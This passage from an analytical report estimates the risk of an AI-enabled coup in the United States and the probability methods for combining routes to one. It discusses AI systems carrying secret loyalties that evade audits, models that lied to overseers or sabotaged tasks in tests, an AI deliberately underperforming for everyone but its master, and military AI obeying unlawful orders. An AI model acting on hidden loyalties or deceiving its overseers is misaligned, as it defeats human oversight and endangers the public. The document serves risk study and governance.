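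Davidson's doubt is also weaker than it looks, because he doesn't think a plotter needs all the systems. If a tenth could be enough, the loyalty only has to survive in that share of the equipment. With 200 equally important systems, each with an independent 20% chance of carrying the loyalty, a plotter would almost certainly reach a tenth, but at 5% each he would almost certainly fall short. But the chances are linked, since a review method that misses a flaw in one system will probably miss similar flaws in others. An estimator should therefore put most of the probability on either nearly all the attempts to plant the loyalty failing or a great many succeeding.

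On balance the evidence lowers this step, mainly because Davidson's point about specialised systems applies however good the loyal AI is at passing tests.

### Would the plotter trust it?

Filan raised a different difficulty for company heads considering a coup. An AI that can hide its loyalty to its maker can also hide goals of its own. If a chief executive is 95% sure that his AI is loyal to him, a coup would still carry a 1 in 20 chance of handing the world to the AI, and he already has a comfortable life to lose.

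Davidson was not convinced, because a company that sells a powerful model has already accepted some risk that the model has hidden goals, and training it to be loyal need not add much to that risk. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can deceive its own makers. A million AI workers could spend months teaching a model to pass outsiders' tests, while a model with hidden goals of its own would have to work out how to pass all the tests by itself. The company could also keep its best tests out of the training and use them to check whether the loyalty was genuine.

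Filan then pointed out that a plotter has to train the model and also spread it through the army faster than he otherwise would. The more powerful the AI becomes, the worse it would be if he were wrong about it. Davidson had not thought of this and agreed that it offered some hope, at least with executives who take the risk of AI takeover seriously. He expected many companies to spread their AI widely anyway.

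Experiments since then give plotters more reason to hesitate. Pistillo and colleagues list studies in which AI models lied to their overseers, sabotaged tasks and tried to gain permissions they did not have. Most were artificial tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a reckless executive could dismiss them. They would probably have some effect on a cautious one, so they slightly lower the probability that a company head goes ahead with a coup. They barely affect a president with openly loyal robots, unless he too thinks the robots might turn on him.

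### How exclusive is access to the best AI?

Davidson and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would hold back their most dangerous capabilities, and two companies did so in 2026. In the spring Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to its own staff, a few customers, and the partners in Project Glasswing, a group including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase that would use the model for defence. In September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues add that the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, reportedly uses limited-release models for cybersecurity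 work, mainly to scan computer systems for exploitable weaknesses.

So far, the people with the best hacking AI have included staff at dozens of organisations, which makes a conspiracy among them hard to imagine. Their lead is also short. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That is too little time to build factories and a private army with today's AI, but it might be enough to hack an army that already depended on autonomous systems. A four-month lead would also matter far more once AI was doing most of the research, since the leader could make several years' progress in that time.

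The four months are a poor measure of the lead a plotter would have. A rival company's closed model may be much closer than the best open model, but a comparison of released models leaves out whatever a company uses only internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them. Because these systems can speed up AI research, the leading company can use them to pull further ahead, and it may decide not to sell some of them. When they wrote, Stix and colleagues found no sign that anyone was governing such internal use. However, they reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws and found that most definitions of deploying AI could be read to include it, so regulators might not need new laws to start examining it.

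A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Mythos makes some coups more likely, mainly through the hacking route. Mythos is good evidence for one step of that route, that AI will be able to break into well-defended software quickly. It is no evidence that armies will have enough autonomous systems to be worth taking over. The writer also expects the same skills to spread to rival companies and open models, which would end the plotter's advantage and let defenders use the same tools to find the same holes.

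The best reply is that repairs are slow. Anthropic has said that protecting the world's digital infrastructure might take years. If so, a defender with a few months' head start would still have many vulnerabilities to fix when everyone else got the tools. This makes disruption more likely, but raises the risk of a coup only slightly.

The forum writer is more persuasive about who makes the decisions. Anthropic chose by itself which organisations would get help with their defences, and the writer expects that anyone planning a coup would try to pressure, win over or infiltrate a company in that position. The events of 2026 therefore support the premise that a few people control the AI, but they give much less support to the premise that those people keep a large lead for as long as a coup would take.

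### How automated are armies, and who commands them?

Three of the six routes need an army that already uses autonomous systems. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive aims to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, according to DoD ManTech, a Defense Department website. Some weapons need an extra review by senior officials before development and again before the forces receive them, and those that pass can go into service. Officials can also grant waivers. An enacted law listed in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration.

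On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI more quickly and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. On the directive's scope, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive.

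The memorandum is the best official statement of who may command military AI. It defines the chain of command as the properly designated people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", and it makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for keeping AI within the law. It contains no instructions for an AI system that receives an unlawful order from a commander. That leaves the human commander as the check, but in a coup through a loyal command structure, the commander is the plotter. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but that it was not written with robots in mind. He could not be confident that a line-by-line reading would rule out an army of robots loyal to the president.

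Another clause in the memorandum could make one route harder and another easier. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on, or modify it significantly without the government's approval. This is a sensible protection against a company head with a back door, provided that somebody can find the back door. But it would also prevent a company from turning off its AI if a president used it to seize power. The memorandum's demand for several suppliers makes it harder for any one company to control most of the army and has no obvious drawback.

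Pentagon planners expect to rely less on human decisions over time. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revised military targeting doctrine that officials approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates a move from human-initiated actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and leaves open the possibility that future wars will require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. These accounts can both be true because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present.

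Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want to send the president a nominee for its commander by 7 January and to have the command reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The project's two leaders report directly to Hegseth. They write in their memo that he "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the laws they want.

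How much Congress could do to stop the command is less clear. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did with Space Command in 2019, and that only special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander. That would be one useful check, because the command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters and so leave a plotter with fewer people to win over.

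This doesn't mean that machines are about to replace soldiers. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times, but they do more to let people strike from a distance than to remove people from the war. A coup also involves work besides striking targets. Davidson expects a president with a robot army to use as little force as he can, so that people still see him as legitimate, and to have drones send protesters home without shooting them. People or machines also have to guard the ministries for months.

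The US Army wants to speed up the arrival of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, supply boats, obstacle-clearing equipment, reconnaissance systems, and units that mix crewed and uncrewed vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review. Most of these would support human soldiers or replace vehicle crews, and none is designed to hold a capital city. The office behind the new command is small, and the separate services will still do most of the buying.

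The evidence makes it more likely that the US armed forces will depend heavily on autonomous systems by 2040, 13 years after the planned start of the command. It is weak evidence that robots will have replaced most soldiers by then. A route that requires full replacement should therefore get a much lower probability at this step than one that requires only enough machines to matter in a crisis.

### Would a loyal minority be enough?

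Singh treats a coup as a contest over what soldiers expect one another to do, and Davidson finds this fairly compelling. The plotters' broadcasts therefore have to be believable, so the plotters claim the backing of senior generals and avoid saying that the whole country has always supported them. Their claim becomes more credible with every hour in which nobody contradicts it. Coups often succeed without bloodshed.

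Having armed men is therefore not enough. Filan mentioned Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader whose troops started marching towards Moscow before he gave up. His case fits Singh's theory, though one case can't confirm it. Prigozhin had a fighting force but did not persuade the rest of the army that he had already won.

Davidson suggests that a loyal 10% of the robots could be enough if the rest stay passive, but Singh's evidence comes from people, who hold back because they fear ending up on the losing side. Robots have no such fear. How they act when two people both claim to be in charge depends on their designers' choices, which we can't predict from the history of coups.

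The plotter's chances depend on how many of the other robots would resist. If one in eight were built to defend the elected government, they would make up 11% of the army and outnumber the plotter's 10%. If none were, the plotter might succeed with even less than 10%. Designers may well prefer robots that stop when their orders conflict, because stopping is the safer choice in almost every ordinary accident. Few armies would want a machine that decides which of two rival presidents is legitimate and then opens fire. A cautious design could therefore give a plotter the passive majority he needs.

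Singh's theory does apply to the remaining humans. Soldiers, police and officials who see loyal machines around the parliament and thousands of others standing still would probably conclude that the coup had worked. They would have no safe way to learn that most of the machines simply lacked clear instructions.

The record of democracies is less reassuring than one would hope, especially about executive coups. Davidson cites Hungary's gradual loss of checks and balances as perhaps the best recent example of democratic backsliding. He also notes that President Trump has had friction with the military when he wanted its help against protests. An automated army might carry out such requests without objection.

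For a plotter who already controls part of an automated army, this raises the probability of success well above what the rarity of coups in rich democracies would suggest. It should not raise the probability for plotters who must rely on human troops.

The table gives the direction in which the evidence moves each step, assuming that the earlier steps on the route have happened.

| Step | Main evidence | Direction for that step alone |
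|---|---|---|
| A secret loyalty passes outside audits | Lamerton and Roger: black-box audits rarely found one | Up |
| The company's own staff miss it | Lamerton and Roger: screening the training data worked; stored models can face better tests later | Up slightly if the plotter controls the data, otherwise little change |
| The loyalty reaches the weapons | Davidson on hundreds of specialised systems; MeriTalk on human review of code; Pistillo and colleagues on insider rules that may not cover AI | Down |
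| A company head trusts the AI enough to act | Pistillo and colleagues: models have lied and sabotaged tasks in tests | Down slightly |
| A few people control the strongest AI | Restricted release of Mythos Preview and of Astra's hacking functions | Up |
| They keep a large lead for long enough | Epoch AI's four-month lag; Stix and colleagues on systems that companies may never release | Down for now; unclear once AI does most AI research |
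| AI can break into well-defended systems | Mythos Preview | Up |
| The army depends on autonomous systems by 2040 | White House policy; Vincent on the new command | Up |
| Robots replace most soldiers by 2040 | National Law Review on the Army's plans | Little change |
| Military AI obeys an unlawful order | White House policy leaves the check with human commanders | Up slightly |
| A loyal minority is enough | Singh's theory; Davidson's 10% | Up for automated armies, no change for human ones |

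## Combining routes that are not independent

Evidence about single steps can help an estimator put a probability on each route, but these probabilities must then be combined into one number, and the routes are not independent. A company head with a large lead in AI might be able both to plant secret loyalties in the army's robots and to build his own drones. A weak Congress makes a coup easier for either a president or a company head. The formula for independent routes, which multiplies together each route's chance of failing, leaves out these shared causes.

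### The highest and lowest possible totals

Even someone who knows nothing about the overlap can put limits on the total. The lower limit, as in any disjunctive model, is the chance of the likeliest route. The upper limit is all the chances added together, because the sum counts every future with a coup at least once. For routes with probabilities p1 to pn,

largest of p1, …, pn ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p1 + … + pn

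If two routes each have a 10% chance of success, each succeeds in 100 of 1,000 imagined futures. If they never succeed in the same future, 200 futures contain a coup, and the total risk is 20%. If they are independent, both succeed in 10 futures, so 190 contain a coup and the total risk is 19%. If they always succeed together, the total risk is 10%.

If six routes to a coup each have a 5% probability, the probability of a coup by at least one of them is between 5% and 30%, depending on how much the routes overlap. Assuming independence may sound neutral, but it gives 26%, close to the highest possible total. Routes to a coup have many causes in common, so the right figure is probably lower.

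Some routes make each other less likely. If the government took over the leading AI company, a coup by the president would become more likely and one by the company head much less likely. Suppose there is an even chance of a takeover, which would give the president an 18% chance of a successful coup and the company head a 2% chance, with the figures reversed otherwise. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 19.6% if they are otherwise independent. Compared with the 19% for fully independent routes, routes that never succeed together would add only one point, while routes that always succeed together would subtract nine.

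Overlap has the opposite effect on a chain, raising the chance that every step happens. If two events each have a 10% chance, both happen 1% of the time if they are independent and 10% of the time if they always occur together. The chance of both and the chance of at least one always add up to the sum of the separate probabilities (here 1% + 19%, or 10% + 10%), so overlap raises the first by as much as it lowers the second. Treating overlapping events as independent therefore makes the estimate too low for a chain and too high for a list of routes, which explains some of the gap between conjunctive and disjunctive estimates.

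Whether the estimates for separate routes can be added also depends on what the estimator asked about each one. If the question was in what share of futures the first successful coup would come by that route, the answers can't overlap, so adding them is correct. Most people instead ask in what share of futures the route would work, and adding those answers counts a future twice if two routes work in it. In the earlier example, a company head has a 4% route and a 3% route, and both are open in 2% of futures. The first question might give 4% and 1%, which add up to the correct 5%.

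The upper limit also applies only to the routes on the list. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) rejects methods that add up individual failure probabilities, because the safety of a complex system depends on how its parts interact. A coup plot could likewise combine parts of two routes, for example if officers used a company's back door to control the army's robots. If no route on the list covers that plot, the sum leaves out its probability.

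### One condition behind every route

Every route requires AI capable enough to help someone seize power. To account for a shared condition like this, an estimator assumes it holds, estimates the probability of each route on that assumption, combines those probabilities, and multiplies the result by the probability of the condition.

The three 12.5% routes in this report's first example combine to 33% if they are independent. But if all three require an AI that has a 50% chance of existing, each route has a 25% chance given the AI. At least one then succeeds in 58% of the futures with the AI, and multiplying by 50% once, after combining the routes, gives 29%. Someone who combines the 12.5% figures and then halves the result gets 16.5%, which double-counts the chance that the AI never arrives.

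A shared condition matters most when it is unlikely. If the AI had a 15% chance of existing, a route with a 12.5% overall probability would have to succeed in 83% of the futures where the AI exists. Three such routes, if otherwise unrelated, would make a coup almost certain in those futures, so the total would be just under 15%. The total can never exceed the probability of a condition that every route needs. When the routes are unlikely, correcting for a shared condition changes little. Three routes at 2% each give a total of 5.9% if they are independent, and 5.8% if they share a 50% condition and are otherwise unrelated.

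Routes can still share causes once the AI exists. Suppose American institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong when it arrives, and each of the three routes has a 40% chance of success if they are weak and 10% if they are strong. Each route's average chance is still 25%. At least one route succeeds in 78% of the weak futures and 27% of the strong ones, an average of 53%. Multiplying by the 50% chance that the AI arrives gives 26%. Accounting for the shared need for AI lowered the original 33% by four points, and accounting for the shared institutions lowered it by less than three more.

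The AI skills that different routes rely on may also arrive together. Davidson and colleagues think that once AI can do AI research, progress may be so fast that AI becomes powerful at weapons design, hacking and persuasion at about the same time. A president who needs an AI political strategist and a company head who needs an AI weapons designer might then get them in the same year. If that is right, an estimator should not treat "AI can persuade" and "AI can design weapons" as independent.

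### Formal tools for dependence

Risk modellers know about this problem but mostly don't solve it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are unrelated, which is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. These relationships are hard to model because there are so many of them. Five inputs have ten pairs, and ten inputs have 45.

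Describing six coup routes and the overlap between every pair takes 21 numbers, one for each route and one for each of the 15 pairs. Conditioning on a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether institutions are weak, takes 13, which are the probability of the fact and each route's probability if the fact is true and if it is false. The shorter method misses any overlap that the fact doesn't explain, but a person can give a reason for each of the 13 numbers.

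Statisticians also use copulas. For two yes-or-no events, a copula is a function C that takes their separate probabilities and returns the probability that both happen. The chance of at least one is then

p1 + p2 − C(p1, p2)

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) sets out the theorem behind this, Sklar's theorem, by which any joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions and a copula that joins them. A modeller can therefore estimate how likely each event is before deciding how closely the events are linked. The three totals for the pair of 10% routes correspond to three copulas. Multiplying the probabilities gives a joint probability C of 1%, taking the smaller one gives 10%, and the lowest possible copula gives zero. Other copulas give values between zero and 10%. The Gaussian copula, a common choice, gives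 about 3.2% with a correlation of 0.5, for a total of about 17%.

Perrier's example is a business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Costs and delays at these three stages can take any value, and the firm can record them. Nobody has records of coups by company heads and presidents with superhuman AI, so a correlation of 0.5 would be a guess that no one could check. It is easier to estimate how often a company head could also take power in the futures where a president could. If the answer is 40%, both routes are open in 4% of futures and at least one is open in 16%. People can argue about the 40% by describing those futures.

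Bayesian networks show the causes explicitly. The modeller draws each event as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and gives every event a probability for each combination of its causes. The calculation with weak and strong institutions is a very small network. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls these networks particularly promising for overlapping risk pathways.

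Bayesian networks have two drawbacks for estimating coup risk. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and each further cause doubles the number. A standard network also can't contain a loop, as Jackson and colleagues note, and the risk factors for a coup form one. Exclusive access to AI makes it easier to plant a secret loyalty that nobody can detect. According to Davidson and colleagues, a secretly loyal AI could then give its master exclusive access by helping him fully while deliberately performing badly for everyone else. To fit this loop into a network, the modeller has to give each year its own events, so that access in 2031 affects loyalties in 2032, which affect access in 2033. Each extra year needs more invented numbers, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in such additions can defeat their purpose. One or two well-chosen shared conditions are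 probably enough for a rough estimate of coup risk.

### Do interacting risk factors raise the total?

Davidson and colleagues claim that the interactions between their three risk factors make the risk "even higher than if the risk factors were independent". This seems to contradict the arithmetic above, in which links between routes lower the total. An example with invented numbers shows when they are right.

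Suppose there is a 30% chance that a few people have exclusive access to the best AI and a 10% chance that important systems have secret loyalties. The chance of a coup is 10% if only one of these conditions holds, 30% if both do, and zero if neither does. If the two conditions are independent, both hold in 30 of 1,000 possible futures, exclusive access alone in 270, and secret loyalties alone in 70. Coups happen in 9, 27 and 7 of these, respectively, so the total risk is 43 in 1,000, or 4.3%.

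Suppose exclusive access raises the chance of secret loyalties to 40%, because a chief executive with the best AI can hide the loyalties he plants. Of 1,000 futures, 120 have both factors, 180 have only exclusive access and 70 have only secret loyalties. Coups occur in 36, 18 and 7 of these, respectively. The total risk is 6.1%, so the claim holds for these numbers.

The total rises partly because secret loyalties have become more common, occurring in 190 futures instead of 100, and partly because they now tend to occur where somebody also has exclusive access. If they occurred in 190 futures but were unrelated to access, the total would be 5.5%, so about two-thirds of the rise comes from their being more common. Someone who borrows an expert's 10% estimate for secret loyalties and raises it to account for access could count the same interaction twice, because the expert may already have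 been thinking of a chief executive with exclusive access.

The result also depends on how much more likely a coup is when both factors are present than when only one is. The table shows results for different chances of a coup when both are present. In the middle column, each factor is as common as in the unrelated case, but both are present in 60 futures instead of the 30 expected by chance.

| Chance of a coup with both factors | Unrelated factors | Same frequencies, but often together | Access raises secret loyalties to 40% |
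|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 6.1% |

If having both factors is no more dangerous than having one, the interaction doesn't raise the risk, because the extra secret loyalties appear only in futures where somebody already has exclusive access, and there they add nothing. If the risk from having both equals the sum of the risks from each alone, the total risk rises when access causes more secret loyalties, but not when the two merely tend to occur together. That tendency raises the risk by itself only if having both is more dangerous than the sum, as in the bottom row. This is impossible if each factor is very dangerous alone. For example, if each gave a 60% chance of a coup, both together would have to give more than 120%.

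The claim looks right for a company head. Without a lead in AI, he has to hide secret loyalties from auditors whose tools are as good as his. With a lead but no loyal machines in the army, he has to build a force of his own. Having both solves both problems, though with a big enough lead he could build his own drones and have little need of the army's robots. The case is weaker for a president. Davidson and colleagues suggest that he could ask an AI adviser that only he can use how to get loyal systems into the army, and whether they are loyal enough to support a coup. That makes a loyal army more likely. But once he commands robots that will obey an illegal order, having better AI than his rivals adds much less.

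The claim is consistent with the earlier arithmetic because risk factors differ from complete routes. Risk factors are parts of a route, so a plot that needs two of them is more likely to succeed when they occur together. Complete routes are alternatives, so a future in which two of them succeed counts only once toward the total risk. An estimator can therefore accept the claim and still expect the total risk from several routes to be well below the sum of their individual risks.

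### Too many routes, each a little too likely

The reverse multiple-stage fallacy overestimates a total risk by giving each route in a list too high a probability, just as Yudkowsky's original fallacy underestimates it by giving each step in a chain too low a probability. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each 3%, because 3% feels like almost nothing, gets a total of about 26%. If the right figure for each route was 1%, the total should have been about 10%. People rarely write this calculation out. They more often say that the risk is disjunctive and leave the reader to imagine a large total, so nobody can check the figure for any route.

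Reluctance to give estimates near zero is one cause of inflated totals, and estimating the parts separately is another. In one psychology experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Other people, asked separately, gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Each death counts under only one of these causes, so overlap can't explain the extra 15 points.

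A third cause mirrors Silver's mistake about Trump. If an estimator takes the routes in order, each later route needs a probability given that the earlier ones failed. In the example with a 50% chance of capable AI, the first route has a 12.5% chance. If it fails, it is slightly more likely that capable AI never arrived, so the second route's chance falls to 10.7%. If that fails too, the third has a 9% chance. These falling figures give the correct total of 29%, whereas using 12.5% for every route gives 33%. It helps to ask how often each new route works in the futures where all the earlier ones fail. For the eighth or ninth route, the answer is often close to zero.

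These errors match the ones in chains because at least one route succeeds exactly when not all of them fail. Someone who gives 12 independent routes a 5% chance each is also saying that a country stays safe only by passing 12 tests with a 95% chance each. The chance of passing them all is 54%, which leaves a 46% chance of a coup. If the right figure for each test is 99%, the chance of staying safe is 89%. An error of four points on each test becomes an error of 35 points in the total. This is the reversed bias that Soares pointed out to Carlsmith.

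The number of steps or routes is therefore weak evidence about the total risk. A chain of ten steps at 99% each still gives about 90%, and ten routes at 0.1% each still give at most 1%. People who disagree about the risk of a coup would do better to argue about particular probabilities than about whether it comes from one chain or several routes.

Some of the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried more about missing scenarios, and suggested that many current methods produce lower bounds. That is reasonable if the probability given to each route is sound and the list accounts for overlap between routes. If the probabilities are inflated and overlapping routes are treated as independent, the total can be too high even when the list omits half the possibilities. The probabilities and the treatment of overlap both need checking before anyone calls the total a lower bound.

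### Many projects, countries and years

A popular argument about AI takeover combines the conjunctive and disjunctive models. According to this argument, any one AI project causes a catastrophe only if several things go wrong together, so the risk from that project is conjunctive and fairly small. But people will build many powerful systems, and every one has to be safe, so the total risk is disjunctive and much larger. The same argument can apply to coups, with years or countries in place of projects. If the risk of a coup is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one coup is about 18% over 20 years and 40% over 50.

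A small yearly risk can add up over many years, which is a good reason not to dismiss it. This is especially true of AI-enabled coups, because one success could be enough if the new ruler stays in power indefinitely. But the risk in one year is not independent of the risk in other years.

Much of the uncertainty is about what sort of country the United States will be, which doesn't change every year. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its institutions are sound and the risk of a coup is 0.1% a year, and a 10% chance that they are hollow and the risk is 9.1%. The average risk for the first year is 1%. Over 20 years, the chance of a coup is 85% if the institutions are hollow and 2% if they are sound, for a weighted average of 10%. Treating each year as an independent 1% risk would give 18%. After ten years without a coup, the risk for the next year would be about 0.5%, because a coup would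 probably have happened already if the institutions were hollow.

A plot can also carry over from one year to the next. A secret loyalty planted in the third year may still be there in the ninth. Perrier models such processes with Markov chains, in which a system moves between a few states and the chance of each move depends on the current state. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that somebody gets into a position to stage a coup. In each later year, a person in that position has a 10% chance of taking power and a 30% chance of losing the position. The probability of a coup within ten years is then 15%. The annual risk is zero in the first year, 1% in the second and nearly 2% by the fifth, so judging the danger by the first two years would badly underestimate the risk in later years.

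Both sides also learn from past attempts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of attackers who send fraudulent emails and use what they learned from 100 failures to design the next attempt. Treating the attempts as independent then makes eventual success look less likely than it is. Defenders also adapt, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that a model of one typical attack can describe a whole year, let alone several. A failed coup usually ends the plotter's career, but others can study it. It may also frighten a legislature into passing rules it would otherwise have put off. If a secret loyalty doesn't work and nobody finds it, only the plotter learns from the failure. Learning therefore probably favours the government where attempts are public and the plotter where they are hidden.

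Repeated chances add up more across countries, since a coup in one doesn't stop a coup in another. If 20 countries each had a 1% chance by 2040, the chance of at least one coup would be 18% if they were independent, and about 17% if all of them depended on AI with a 50% chance of arriving. It would be lower still if several armies bought robots from the same company with the same back door. These figures are for the world as a whole, and the other countries have little effect on the risk in the United States.

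The argument is weakest for AI projects. More projects mean more chances for an accident, since one careless developer can be enough, but each extra company could oppose a coup as well as plot one. Its engineers can test a rival's systems, its AI can defend the army's networks, and it can sell the government an alternative. If one dominant company had a 10% chance of staging a successful coup, and each of five equal companies had a 1% chance, the five together would have a chance of at most 5%. Applying the dominant company's 10% to each of the five would give 41%, but that assumes none of them would obstruct another.

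## The same judgements under different structures

Two people can agree on every probability in a coup estimate and still publish totals nearly ten times apart if they disagree about which routes to count, how far the routes overlap, and whether to include the chance that the AI is never built. A worked example shows how much each choice changes the total. Its numbers are invented, so only the differences between the totals matter.

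### Ten invented numbers

The event is still an AI-enabled coup that takes control of the US federal government by the end of 2040 and lasts at least a year. Every route requires AI that surpasses top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, and that arrives early enough for a plotter to use. In the example, this shared condition has a 40% chance. Each of the other nine numbers is conditional on it and on the earlier steps in that number's route.

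| Route | First step | Next step | Last step | Chance given the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalties | Somebody at an AI company plants a loyalty that audits miss: 30% | The loyalty spreads to enough military systems for a coup: 30% | The plotter gives the order, wins and lasts a year: 50% | 4.5% |
| Head of state with loyal forces | The armed forces field enough AI systems that put the president's orders above the law: 30% | A president orders them to help him take power illegally: 50% | He wins and lasts a year: 60% | 9% |
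| Exclusive access | A few people keep AI far stronger than anyone else's for long enough to act: 40% | They use it to hack the army's systems or build a force of their own: 30% | They attempt a coup, win and last a year: 40% | 4.8% |

Out of 10,000 imagined futures, 4,000 contain the AI. In 1,200 of those, somebody plants a secret loyalty that audits miss. The loyalty spreads to enough military systems in 360 of the 1,200, and the plotter takes power and keeps it in 180 of the 360. The same arithmetic gives 360 futures in which the president takes power and keeps it, and 192 in which the group with exclusive access does.

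The list is deliberately short. It groups hacking with a private drone army because both depend on a large lead in AI. It leaves out executive coups that rely on voters and coups in which officers deceive a human army, so a real estimate would need more rows. Some of the figures are also debatable. A 50% chance that a president would order a coup sounds very high, though it applies only in futures where the armed forces have already fielded machines that would obey him.

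### Five totals

Someone who pictures an AI-enabled coup as a chief executive with a back door into the army's robots will multiply 40% by 4.5% and get 1.8%. That is a correct estimate for that plot, but it is a mistake to present it as the risk of any AI-enabled coup.

| Structure | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-loyalty chain alone | 40% × 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Three routes that overlap as much as possible | 40% × 9% | 3.6% |
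| Three routes, independent once the AI exists | 40% × (1 − 0.955 × 0.91 × 0.952) | 6.9% |
| Three routes that never work in the same future | 40% × (4.5% + 9% + 4.8%) | 7.3% |
| Three independent routes, with the shared condition forgotten | 1 − 0.955 × 0.91 × 0.952 | 17.3% |

Counting all three routes raises the total from 1.8% to 6.9%, if they are independent once the AI exists. Leaving out the shared condition, that the AI exists, raises it to 17.3%. Treating the routes as mutually exclusive instead of independent adds only 0.4 percentage points to the 6.9%. For these inputs, including all the routes and keeping the shared condition matter more than whether the routes are independent or exclusive.

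Whether the routes are independent or exclusive matters little because two unlikely routes rarely work in the same future. If the president's route and the secret-loyalty route are independent, both work in only 0.4% of the futures with the AI. The difference would matter more if the routes were more likely. If each were five times as likely, the total would be 27% for three independent routes and 37% for three exclusive ones.

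Complete overlap makes a bigger difference, cutting the total to 3.6%. But it would mean that a company head could take power only in futures where the president could too. That is hard to believe, because a company head may have his best chance when the president is weak, or when the army has been careful about whom its machines obey. Suppose instead that the president's route also works in half the futures where each smaller route works, and that the smaller routes don't coincide outside those futures. At least one route then works in 360 + 90 + 96 = 546 futures out of 10,000, or 5.5%.

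The 17.3% is the chance of a coup if the AI arrives, not the overall chance, so two forecasters who quote 7% and 17% may hold the same beliefs. Mistaking one figure for the other is a much bigger error than treating the routes' overall chances as independent. Combining 1.8%, 3.6% and 1.9% that way gives 7.2%, which is only slightly off.

A single chain can also reach 6.9% if its premises are broad enough. With these numbers, at least one plotter reaches the last step in 32% of the futures with the AI, and at least one succeeds in 54% of those. Multiplying 40%, 32% and 54% gives 6.9%. But the 32% covers three plots, and an estimator who considers only secret loyalties when choosing that figure will write 9%. The total will then drop to 1.9%, even though the premise is worded to cover every plotter. A chain with broad premises is reliable only if the estimator has worked through each route.

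### Better figures or a better structure

An estimator who thinks the total is too low can also try to correct it by reconsidering each step more carefully, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Changing the estimate for one step on each route shows roughly how much this helps.

If a secret loyalty has got past the auditors, the company that made the AI probably has a large lead. Davidson and colleagues point out that such a company could become the main supplier of AI for developing military systems, and the only one with enough expertise to vet them, so the chance that the loyalty spreads might be 50% rather than 30%. A president whose forces put him above the law may be more ruthless than most, so the chance that he orders a coup might be 70% rather than 50%. A group that kept a very large lead probably did so because its AI was improving itself extremely fast. Hadshar told 80,000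 Hours that a company could secretly build a robot army only in that kind of world, so the chance that such a group gains the means might be 50% rather than 30%.

| Step with a new figure | Old | New | Route's chance given the AI | Total for three independent routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loyalty spreads to enough military systems | 30% | 50% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| The president orders a coup | 50% | 70% | 12.6% | 8.2% |
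| The group with exclusive access gains the means | 30% | 50% | 8% | 8.0% |
| All three | | | | 10.2% |

Each change adds between 1 and 1.3 points to the total, about three times as much as switching from independent to exclusive routes. Together they add more than 3 points. But better figures can't make up for the routes that a single chain leaves out. With the higher figure, the secret-loyalty chain rises from 1.8% to 3%. Even if a planted loyalty were certain to reach the weapons, the chain would give 6%, still less than the three-route total with the original figures.

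Thinking harder about a step can also lower its estimated probability. Davidson and colleagues note that loyal AI would serve the immediate goals of heads of state, so they have reasons to want it even if they do not intend to seize power. A president's loyal army is therefore weaker evidence about his intentions than it first appears. If the chance that he orders a coup is 20% instead of 50%, the total falls from 6.9% to 4.9%, a bigger change than any single increase in the table.

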